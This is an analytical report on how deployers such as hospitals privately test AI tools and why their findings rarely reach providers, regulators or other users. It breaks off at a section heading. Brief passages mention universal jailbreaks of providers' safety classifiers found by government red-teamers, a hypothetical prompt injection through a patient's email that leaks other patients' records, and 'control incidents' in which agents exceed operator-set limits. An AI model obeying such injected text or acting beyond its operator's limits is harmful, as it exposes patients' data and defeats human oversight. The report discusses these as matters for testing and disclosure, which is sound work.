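# Private AI evaluation by deployers and what the public learns about AI risk

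## What deployers test, and how much of AI evaluation they now do

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of its behavior, with a rule for judging its outputs. The best-known evaluations are public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. Anyone can look up a benchmark's method and scores. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and customers use them to compare models.

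A provider is an organisation, such as OpenAI or Google, that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, a bank or a law firm, that uses an AI system in its own work. Deployers run evaluations too. A hospital may test a product on its own past cases before staff rely on it, and may keep checking the output afterwards. An evaluation is private if the organisation that ran it keeps the tasks, the results or both to itself.

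Private evaluation matters to AI risk because deployers see their systems at work on real material and can find failures that nobody else has seen. Some of these failures are safety-relevant, meaning they could cause serious harm if they recurred in use, whether or not they already have. Regulators would want to know about such failures to judge whether a product on the market is safe enough. Researchers would want to know what conditions produced them and how often they happened. Other deployers of the same product may need only a warning precise enough to test for. For example, a one-line notice that a product sometimes leaves out drug allergies would be very useful to other hospitals but nearly useless for research.

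How much these groups are missing depends partly on how much testing deployers do and whether public testing has shrunk. There is some evidence, though less than one might expect, that evaluation has moved from public benchmarks to private testing.

### A private evaluation, step by step

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) is a primer for business leaders on how to build this sort of test ("eval" is short for evaluation). OpenAI distinguishes "frontier" evals, which its researchers use to measure how well models perform across many domains, from "contextual" evals, which an organisation designs for one product or internal workflow. It recommends contextual evals because good results on frontier evals do not ensure that a model will perform well in a particular business setting.

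A deployer uses a model together with instructions, search tools, an interface and a workflow, and any of these can change the result. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside two commercial agent products on a set of tasks from seven companies. It averaged 64.41 points out of 100 in one product and 53.45 in the other, a gap that no one could have predicted from a score for the model alone.

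OpenAI divides the work into three steps: specify, measure and improve. In an invented example, a hospital group has bought a model that drafts discharge summaries, the documents from which patients and their family doctors learn what happened in hospital and which medicines to take. Such a product is ordinary. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 34% of US hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients in 2025. Of those hospitals, 67% used only the tool from their electronic health record supplier.

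To specify, the hospital forms a small team of doctors, pharmacists and technical staff, who write down in plain terms what the tool is for. For each step of the workflow, from patient record to signed summary, they define what success looks like and what to avoid. Then they collect dozens of example inputs and pair each with the output their best clinicians would want. OpenAI calls this collection the golden set. The team also reads 50 to 100 drafts from an early version of the system, sorts the mistakes into types (perhaps wrong doses and missing follow-up appointments) and counts each type.

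The team measures the tool's performance under conditions close to those on the ward. OpenAI advises testers to use real cases wherever possible and to add rare ones where a mistake would have serious consequences. The hospital picks 300 past stays, some with long medication lists and recorded allergies. A second language model can grade the drafts if experts regularly audit its grading and read the system's logs themselves. In one of the 300 cases, the draft omits a drug allergy listed in the patient's record.

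A doctor who relied on that summary could prescribe the drug. Nobody did, because the draft never left the test, but the failure is still relevant to safety. The pattern of good results with a rare grave mistake is realistic. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and related clinical work, found that output could be good on average and still contain serious errors.

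To make improvements, a team can refine the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), change which data the model can access, or revise the test. The hospital's staff add a line to the prompt telling the model to copy the allergy list in full. They run the case again, the allergy appears, and they add the case to their golden set. After launch, they log inputs and outputs, send a sample to expert reviewers, and use the reviewers' judgements to update the test. Over time, this gives them a dataset that competitors would find hard to copy. They share none of this with anyone outside the hospital, including the provider, regulators and other hospitals that use the same product.

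This hospital has followed every step in the primer, and its patients are safer for it. No public benchmark would have caught the omission in the hospital's own records and set-up. The primer's steps don't include reporting failures to outsiders. The closest is a footnote inviting customers to contribute to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of real-world work.

The staff also have not established where the fault lay. The model may tend to drop allergies from long records, or the hospital's own software may have passed along the allergy list in a form the model could not read. In the second case, the failure matters little to anyone with different software. A prompt change that makes the symptom disappear does not show which explanation is right. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models, and 17 of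 them had trouble turning test results into concrete improvements. Often they could not tell which part of the system had caused a bad output. One described needing a separate set of tests to find out which combination of six components was to blame. A deployer can therefore find a real safety problem without knowing whether it affects anyone else.

### Why buyers came to lean less on public benchmarks

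This is partly because public benchmarks were never much help in the final decision to buy. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, including academics, policy analysts and people who build products. The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. A low score could stop a model from being used, but a high score did not guarantee that it would be, and people in product and policy work often also built internal tests or judged the model in some other way. Interviewees repeatedly described a gap between the task in the benchmark and the task they had in mind.

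Interviews that van der Maden and colleagues conducted from February to May 2025 support this. Several practitioners looked at public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model. None ran a general benchmark suite to test the finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar recommend that companies test individual workflows, before release and in use, and stop treating leaderboards as a picture of reality. Both run organisations that carry out evaluations, so they have a stake in this advice, but it matches what the interviewees said they were already doing.

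A separate defect is contamination, which occurs when test questions reach a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students an exam's problems and solutions beforehand. SWE-bench Verified is a clear case of a public test that lost its value. Its scores had been standard in model announcements, so its decline mattered to anyone choosing a coding tool.

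SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to fix it. Tests that the model cannot see check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older set. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers checked the problems, with three reviewing each one. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended that other developers stop too.

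OpenAI gave two reasons. First, its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Because OpenAI audited only problems that models kept failing, that percentage does not apply to the whole set; the flawed problems it found make up roughly 16% of the 500. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, and Epoch AI's page now carries the label "Flawed".

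The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check how much of the benchmark they could reproduce. For certain tasks, all three produced the original human fix or specific wording from the problem. Google's model could give details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the announcement, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had been exposed to in training.

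In February, OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way, as the replacement. The success rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks. One review, by AI agents under human supervision, marked 200 as broken, and another, by software engineers, marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, on 8 July 2026 according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). Buyers who followed OpenAI's advice therefore lost two benchmarks in less than five months.

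Private tests are less prone to contamination, which happens when questions posted publicly end up in a model's training data. OpenAI called in February for more benchmarks with private tasks for this reason. A hospital's 300 past cases have never been on the web, and although they could still reach a provider through the hospital's use of the product, a contract can prevent that. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a team working with medical records whose agreement with its model provider rules out training on the team's data. Such a clause protects patients' privacy and also keeps the test cases out of training data. Publishing the cases in full would remove this advantage, so anyone who wants deployers to share their findings needs a way for them to do so without releasing the questions.

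Keeping a test private doesn't prevent it from being faulty, though. Three reviewers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed faulty tests. A hospital's own test can be just as faulty, and it has no outsider to audit it.

### How much testing deployers do

Pan and colleagues ran the broadest study of current practice. It covers agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in full or pilot use. They also ran an online survey that drew valid answers from 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. They spread the survey through events, an online course and social media, so the response rate is unknown. They warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

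Of the 31 respondents who answered their question about evaluation methods, 74% ticked human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check the outputs. Respondents could tick several methods, and 52% ticked grading by a language model and 42% ticked fixed rules. One of their headline findings is that 74% of deployed agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question did not measure which method respondents relied on most. The interviews do support a large role for people, since every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge paired it with human review.

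Another headline figure, that 75% of teams use no formal benchmarks, refers to 15 of the 20 interviewed teams, which had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They compared versions by showing them to different users, collected feedback and watched the system at work. The other five teams built their own sets, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. None of the 20 teams appears to have relied on a public benchmark to judge its agent. The golden-set method in OpenAI's primer therefore matches the practice of the more thorough teams, not the typical one.

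The reasons the teams gave suggest that many deployers had no suitable public benchmark to abandon. In regulated fields such as insurance, there was hardly any public data to test on, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Others adapted their product so heavily to each client that no standard test would fit. Programming is unusual in that a computer can check the answer by running the code, which is one reason SWE-bench could exist.

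Lu and colleagues surveyed a smaller and more uniform group. They invited 50 AI product companies connected with one startup accelerator, and 27 (54%) answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Seven of the 27 had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Nine relied solely on inspecting a small set of sample cases by hand, and three had a structured test set with automated scoring. At 19 companies, the developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen had low confidence that a new version of their product was better than the one before. Sixteen named unstable or inconsistent output as a main technical difficulty and only four named safety or compliance risks, which suggests that much of this testing is not aimed at safety-relevant failures.

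These companies build products on other companies' models and mostly sell them to businesses or consumers, so they are providers to their own customers and not quite deployers. The same is true of part of Pan and colleagues' sample, where 40% of the agents served external customers and 52% served the organisation's own employees. Such companies may face different pressures about disclosure than a hospital or a bank does, so the two surveys are only a rough guide to how deployers in the strict sense behave.

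The best numbers on deployers' own evaluations come from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveys the chief executive of every US hospital about information technology. The 2024 survey covered predictive AI, software that estimates things like a patient's risk of readmission, and asked what share of these models the hospital had evaluated on its own patients' data. Of the 4,376 non-federal general hospitals, 2,253 (51.5%) responded, and the analysts weighted the answers to adjust for nonresponse. Among hospitals with predictive AI built into their record system, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Some respondents did not know whether their hospital had done these evaluations (15% for accuracy and 21% for bias).

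Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but reported lower figures, probably because they also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. They found that 65.6% of hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy and 52.9% did so for bias. They also looked at monitoring after a model goes into use, and found that 32.6% of hospitals with predictive models carried out none of the three checks on most of their models. Of these hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI.

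Money and expertise seem to explain some of the difference between hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which analysed the 2023 survey. Better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that used models from outside developers. Rural and poorly funded hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which may suit patient populations quite unlike their own. The hospitals that would benefit most from other hospitals' findings are therefore often the least able to evaluate models themselves.

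None of this covers the tool in the invented example. In the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. They report adoption, where the tools came from and what hospitals used them for, but not testing. Hospitals may well check their discharge summaries as carefully as their readmission scores, but we can't tell from these figures. The habits they formed with predictive models may not transfer, because a hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, whereas somebody has to read a summary against the record to find what is missing.

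No study here shows whether private testing has replaced public testing, because that would require comparable measures of both from at least two dates. The surveys by Pan and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues each cover a single point in time. The hospital survey was repeated, and local testing grew between 2023 and 2024: the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their predictive models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. But there is no matching count of public testing. Providers still publish benchmark scores with their releases, and buyers still use leaderboards to draw up a shortlist. The evidence is consistent with deployers adding private tests while public testing continues much as before. It seems fairly safe to conclude that deployers now do a substantial amount of testing and that public scores do not determine what they adopt.

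### Testing that leaves no record

The surveys' counts of evaluation also include a good deal of activity that would be useless to outsiders even if deployers shared it. Twelve of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed started with what they called vibe checks, in which they tried the system and formed an impression. Only three could clearly explain what they did during these checks. Only six of the 19 described documenting their evaluation practices and sharing them with colleagues. One said that some teams launch without evaluating.

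van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a sensible response to systems that behave unpredictably, and they may be right that an experienced person trying things out notices faults that a metric would miss. For the purpose of warning others, however, an impression is a poor thing to have. It has no fixed set of cases, no rule for what counts as a failure and no denominator, the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred. The human checking that Pan and colleagues found so widespread can have the same weakness. An expert who approves or corrects each output as it appears may prevent a great deal of harm, but unless someone logs the corrections, the organisation will not know a year later how many there were.

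Many hospitals also appear to lack good records of their AI systems. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-generated software in health care, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days. Only 29% had enforced policies for keeping an inventory of their AI systems and tracing where they came from. These figures are second-hand and rest on the leaders' own answers rather than an inspection. Still, a hospital without an inventory of its AI systems would struggle to say which ones it had tested.

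Teams also sometimes know about a fault and leave it alone. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that when test results arrive late in a project, everybody agrees to go live and deal with the matter afterwards, and the team is then "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". Another asked colleagues whether a bad score would ever lead them to pull the product and could get no answer.

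The invented hospital is therefore a favourable case. It has 300 defined test cases, a written standard, a logged failure and a record of the fix, all of which it could share if it chose to or if a law required it. In a hospital that had only tried the tool out for a week, a doctor might have noticed the missing allergy and typed it in without recording the failure.

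## Why findings stay inside the organisation

In the hypothetical hospital, the dropped allergy is now recorded in a test log. Before anyone outside can learn from it, someone has to treat it as a danger to patients and decide whether to tell the supplier. Lawyers may want to approve any written account, and someone then has to find a person or body to send it to. The people who make these decisions often have sensible reasons to stop at one of these steps.

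### Noticing the failure and classifying it

Catching the omission depends on the staff who review the drafts, and they tend to look for what the project promised, usually time savings. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners why they had built their agents, 80% of the 66 who answered cited higher productivity and 12% cited reducing risk. The teams they interviewed commonly measured productivity by comparing how long a task took with and without the agent. That comparison doesn't show whether a summary left out an allergy.

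Once a reviewer has spotted the omission, the project lead decides how to classify it. The team might count it as a "missing field", alongside missing phone numbers. A missing field is an ordinary bug, and the team can close it the same afternoon by changing the prompt. Calling it a patient-safety problem could lead to a review, a delayed launch and awkward questions from management. The milder label is also easy to defend, since the draft never reached a patient. But under that label, anyone who later searched the hospital's safety records for AI failures would not find the omission.

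This account of the project lead's motives is an inference. The closest direct evidence comes from the practitioners in the previous section who described going live with known faults, but they were talking about faults in general.

### Fixing it locally or telling the provider

The technical team usually decides what to do next, and a local fix is quicker than going through the provider. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, which customers cannot inspect or rebuild. Practitioners mostly dealt with unreliable behaviour by changing the system around the model, for example by rewriting prompts or limiting how many steps an agent takes before a person checks its work. The hospital's extra line about allergies is one such fix. Once a fix works, the team gains no immediate benefit from reporting the problem to the provider.

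The hospital would gain something in the longer run from reporting the fault, because a repair by the provider might outlast the hospital's extra line. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become tied to one model's behavior, and that an upgrade can break a system that had worked. But someone has to write the report, answer the provider's questions and show that the fault was not in the hospital's own software.

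Provider contracts let customers decide whether to report what they find. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers give feedback at their own discretion. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers its AI coding tools, invites customers to report defects on request, but doesn't oblige them to give feedback or Cognition to use it. Laws such as the EU AI Act require some deployers to inform the provider in certain cases, but otherwise deployers can keep their findings private.

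A customer that does report gives up control of what it sends. Under xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, xAI owns any feedback. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets OpenAI use feedback without restriction or payment, and Cognition's terms exclude feedback from the customer's confidential information. These terms matter little for a short description of a fault, but they matter more if the hospital wants to attach the test cases it spent months preparing.

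Providers can't simply look for failures in their customers' traffic. Anthropic has promised not to train models on customers' content, and OpenAI has promised not to use it to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Customers have good reason to want these promises, but as a result, the provider's engineers may never learn of an error in a hospital's discharge summary unless the hospital reports it.

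The most useful report would include the patient's record, since the length of the medication list or the format of the allergy entry may have caused the omission, but medical confidentiality restricts sharing it. OpenAI's customers must sign a special addendum before processing protected health information (the US legal term for identifiable patient data), and Cognition's customers need a separate written agreement before submitting it. Pan and colleagues found that some teams used open models because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. The hospital could remove the identifying details or construct a fictional patient with a similar record, but somebody would then have to check that the model still omitted the allergy.

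### What lawyers do to the record

Lawyers get involved because the log could become evidence. If the tool later left an allergy out of a real summary and the patient was harmed, the log would show that the hospital had known about the problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes the general point that a candid report is very valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident and may be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

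In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity exempts material prepared because of expected litigation. An organisation can lose either protection by showing the material to outsiders.

The best evidence of how this affects safety information comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. After an attack, a company's lawyers commonly hire the investigators so that privilege will cover the investigation. All 23 lawyers interviewed said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said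 they routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that under 5% of cases had a formal report.

A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One made many of these lawyers doubt that they could keep such reports from opponents. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at most a quarter did afterwards. When lawyers allowed a report, they edited it heavily. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted no written recommendations, because a client who adopted three out of nine would look negligent if one of the other six could have prevented the next attack.

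Taken together, the reports that did get written gave too favorable a picture, because lawyers were more willing to commission one when the client's defenses had been good or the attack had affected nobody. Lawyers also routinely refused to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police, for fear of losing legal protection.

A company investigating a breach may already expect to be sued, but our hospital has harmed no one, so the closer comparison is with security assessments that companies commission before any attack. Schwarcz and colleagues found more mixed views about these. Most of the lawyers thought the assessments were hard to keep out of court, and several tried to prevent written assessments that made the client look bad. One told the security firm to leave a terrible assessment in draft. The lawyers complained, reasonably, that security firms exaggerate dangers to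 sell more services. Most interviewees thought that fear of disclosure did not really stop companies from testing, because the benefits of finding weaknesses far outweighed the legal risk. If the same holds for AI, liability does more to limit what companies put in writing than to discourage them from testing.

Interviews like these cannot establish how common a practice is, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI testing. However, some legal advice on AI closely follows the cybersecurity model. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke discuss red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Writing while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, they noted that no court had directly ruled on whether privilege covers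 such tests. They thought it probably would if lawyers directed the testing in order to give legal advice.

They suggest splitting the work into two tracks with different teams. One would test ordinary performance, and the other, directed by a lawyer, would look for outputs that could create legal liability. They advise sharing the legal track's results only with the few employees who need them. They consider it safest to tell regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible and only in general terms. A hospital that followed this advice would probably put its most serious findings in the legal track, where the fewest people would see them.

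Doctors found the allergy omission in a test they ran to improve a tool, and Eichen and colleagues warn that privilege is harder to claim for general performance testing. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* similarly warns that reports full of technical findings and recommended repairs look like business documents. Another hospital would most want to read those findings and repairs. Because privilege is hard to claim, the log is probably open to discovery already, and a lawyer who wanted to reduce the legal risk would have to limit what staff wrote down. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's advice to consider preparing no investigative reports at all.

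If a report is privileged, sharing even a brief warning based on it carries some risk of losing that protection. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* cites a 2023 decision in a case about a data breach at a medical debt collector. The court found that the company had lost protection for its full forensic report by disclosing a shorter one. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) reports that courts have increasingly weakened protection for investigators' reports, and that a company can lose it by, for example, sharing a report with an insurer. Shumaker's list of risky recipients includes regulators, law enforcement and even large internal groups such as boards.

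Privilege protects less than it may seem to, because it covers documents and conversations but not the facts in them. Eichen and colleagues point out that an opponent can question employees about a flaw even if the employees learned of it only from a privileged report. A well-kept log can also help the hospital. Eichen and colleagues say the greatest danger arises when a record shows that an organisation found a problem but the organisation cannot show that it acted. This hospital can show that it changed the prompt and ran the case again.

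### Contracts that restrict publication

Even if the lawyers approve, the hospital still has to check its contract with the supplier, because some AI companies forbid customers to publish test results. Cognition's customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services" under the June 2026 version of its agreement. *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026), a record from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes nearly the same words from Luma AI's terms.

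xAI's agreement of April 2025 goes further. Customers may not use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services", which on a literal reading prohibits much of the testing itself. Yet the same agreement requires customers to evaluate the accuracy of outputs as appropriate for their use. The agreement normally caps damages at one year's fees, but the cap does not apply to a customer who breaks these restrictions.

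Clauses that forbid users to publish test results began with databases. According to the trade publication eWEEK, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and two colleagues developed a benchmark in 1982, tested several commercial databases with it and published the results. Oracle's product did badly. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) recounts that Oracle responded by forbidding users to publish benchmarks of its systems, and that most database vendors eventually followed. As a result, published comparisons often don't name the products. Oracle's developer licence still prohibits disclosing benchmark results without the company's consent, and Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes a similar condition from Microsoft's SQL Server licence.

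A vendor can have a fair reason to want some control, since a badly run test can damage a good product. PlanetScale, a database company, has replaced its ban with a rule that lets customers publish if they test in good faith and use a fair and transparent method. Databricks dropped its ban in 2021. Both companies had something to gain from looking open, but their decisions show that a vendor can protect itself against bad tests without prohibiting all tests.

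Bans on publication are not universal in AI, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes one. However, OpenAI's agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, which might cover naming OpenAI as the supplier of a faulty tool. Cognition's ban applies to public statements, and its confidentiality terms allow disclosures that the law requires, so a confidential report to a regulator would raise fewer problems. But our hospital would be bound by the terms of whoever sold it the summary tool, which for most hospitals is the supplier of their record system.

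### Commercial value and the lack of a recipient

Managers may object to disclosure for commercial reasons. OpenAI considers the dataset built up through testing a valuable asset that is hard to copy, and tells business leaders that good evals become "unique differentiators". A company that accepts this has little reason to share its test material. When Pan and colleagues looked for teams to interview, fewer companies were willing to take part because production agents are typically proprietary. The published study hides the identity of every team that did.

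Competition gives a startup selling an AI product more reason to keep its evaluations private than it gives a hospital, which doesn't compete on the quality of its discharge summaries. It is also a better reason to withhold a test than to withhold the results. The hospital's 300 cases and model answers took months of expert work, but the hospital could keep them private and still warn others that the tool sometimes leaves out allergies. Twenty teams did speak to researchers anonymously, which suggests that anonymity overcomes some of the reluctance.

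Even if everyone in the hospital agrees to share the finding, they still need somewhere to send it. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, these include channels for reporting incidents and near misses. But they concern what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator had set. The hospital's finding doesn't fit, because a model that leaves out an allergy has done an assigned task badly. Health care has older schemes for reporting dangers to patients, but a law firm whose research tool had dropped a crucial precedent would have no obvious place to report it.

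### Why too little is shared

Together, these obstacles resemble what economists call a public goods problem. Many people can use a warning about a faulty product without using it up, and whoever produces the warning can't easily charge for it. The hospital bears the cost of producing it, but most of the benefit goes to others.

Let *c* be the burden of reporting on the hospital, in staff time, legal fees and risk, and let *r* be the hospital's benefit, such as a more lasting repair. Suppose *n* other hospitals use the product and each would gain *b* from the warning. The hospital has a selfish reason to report only if *r* is greater than *c*, but the report is worthwhile for all the hospitals together if *r* + *nb* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *r* and *r* + *nb*, the finding stays inside the hospital even though sharing it would do more good than harm.

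In a hypothetical example, a report costs a hospital $20,000 and brings it $2,000 in benefits, while 200 other hospitals gain $1,000 each. The total benefit is $202,000, about ten times the cost, but the reporting hospital loses $18,000. No one has measured the real costs and benefits for AI failures. If the fault was in the hospital's own software, the benefit to each of the other hospitals, *b*, is zero, or negative if they waste time looking for the fault.

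One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that opposing counsel had refused the lawyer's request for the technical traces of an attack, which other companies could use to recognise the same intruder. The lawyer called the refusal "a detriment to the entire community".

### When publication would do harm

Publishing a finding in full can sometimes do harm. If the hospital had found that a sentence hidden in a patient's email could make an AI assistant reveal other patients' records, a detailed public account would help attackers until the provider had fixed the fault. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) accepts a similar concern about AI developers, whose disclosures could help adversaries evade safeguards or show competitors how they work. It recommends publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators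 and trusted third parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also regards many safety-relevant details as "legitimately confidential", and notes that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms. Both papers are about developers, but their reasoning applies reasonably well to deployers.

The risk of helping attackers does not justify withholding all findings. Knowing that a tool leaves out allergies would help a hospital considerably but would be of little use to an attacker.

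Privacy may also improve tests. Staff who expected every result to become public might choose easier cases, and a lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that improving a security system requires frank assessment. Publishing findings also risks false alarms. The hospital never established whether the model or its own software had dropped the allergy, and a public accusation on that evidence could be unfair to the provider.

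### How well the private route works

A confidential report to the provider avoids many of these difficulties. It is unlikely to breach a ban on publication or help an attacker, and the provider is well placed to find the source of the fault. The provider also has a commercial reason to act. It sells to all the other hospitals and can repair the product for them all at once, so it can recover some of *nb* through happier customers. If deployers reported most serious faults to providers, and providers repaired them, it would matter much less that deployers told no one else.

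Deployers have ways to complain, and the feedback clauses suggest that providers expect them to. There is also evidence that providers act on confidential findings. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers at the British and American governments' AI institutes access to unreleased versions of the classifiers that help block harmful use. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many requests. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

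Those testers were invited specialists with unusual access, and they were looking for weaknesses that both companies wanted to find. A hospital reporting a single omitted allergy is in a weaker position. If it bought the tool from its record supplier, its report may have to go through the supplier to reach the model's developer, and the supplier can decide that a local fix is enough. Assessing how providers handle ordinary complaints would require figures on how many faults deployers report, what share of them providers confirm, and how long repairs take. None of the contracts discussed here obliges a provider to publish such figures, and Cognition's agreement expressly frees it from any duty to report how it uses feedback.

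A repair also may not reach everyone. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept running older models alongside newer ones because upgrading would have broken their systems. If the provider corrected the allergy problem only in its next model, those teams would still have the fault and might not know they needed to upgrade. In its clause on updates, OpenAI promises to notify customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do, but not when an update corrects a dangerous error.

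Outsiders can see very little of this. A researcher who tested the summary tool before and after an update might find that it had stopped leaving out allergies, but could not tell from this whether a hospital had reported the fault, how many others had found it, or how long the provider had known.

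## What separate tests cannot show: the statistics of scattered results

The invented hospital was lucky to catch the missing allergy. Suppose the summary tool leaves out an allergy once in every 5,000 summaries, and 200 hospitals each test it on 300 past cases. Most will see nothing wrong, and a few will see a single omission. Even if every hospital is honest and careful, none can work out from its own test how common the failure is, but someone with all 200 sets of results could.

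### What one hospital can learn

Suppose each run fails independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that *n* runs all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* runs with no failures, 3/*n* is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a result known as the "rule of three". For 300 runs the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would produce a failure.

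At a rate just under 1%, a hospital that discharges 20,000 people a year could send out nearly 200 summaries with a missing allergy, even after passing this test. Drug researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects and how many patients took part.

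The error bar that most people learn first does not work here. Its width depends on the observed failure rate, so when a test finds no failures, the width is zero and the hospital would report a failure rate of exactly 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind are usually far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases.

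At the true rate of 1 in 5,000, a hospital with 300 cases has a 5.8% chance of seeing the failure. It would need about 15,000 cases for a 95% chance. The hospital that did see the failure learned little about its rate. The observed rate of one in 300 is 0.33%, about 17 times the true figure, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

The hospital also can't easily tell whether its repair worked, because language models often produce different drafts from the same record. If the old prompt dropped this patient's allergy in one draft out of ten, a single rerun would include the allergy 90% of the time even without a repair. The hospital would need 29 reruns, all including the allergy, to be 95% confident that it had brought the rate below one in ten, and that would only cover one patient's record.

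Repeated runs can reveal more than single ones, though. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would respond to each prompt with some unwanted behavior. The highest probabilities grew regularly as the set of prompts got larger, so the researchers could extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small test to the worst in a large deployment. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. For giving out dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

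That is accurate enough to warn a hospital of trouble, but not to predict how many patients it will affect. The method assumes that prompts in real use resemble the test prompts. The researchers also calculated most of their probabilities from the model's word probabilities, which the buyer of a finished product may not be able to see.

### What the pool adds

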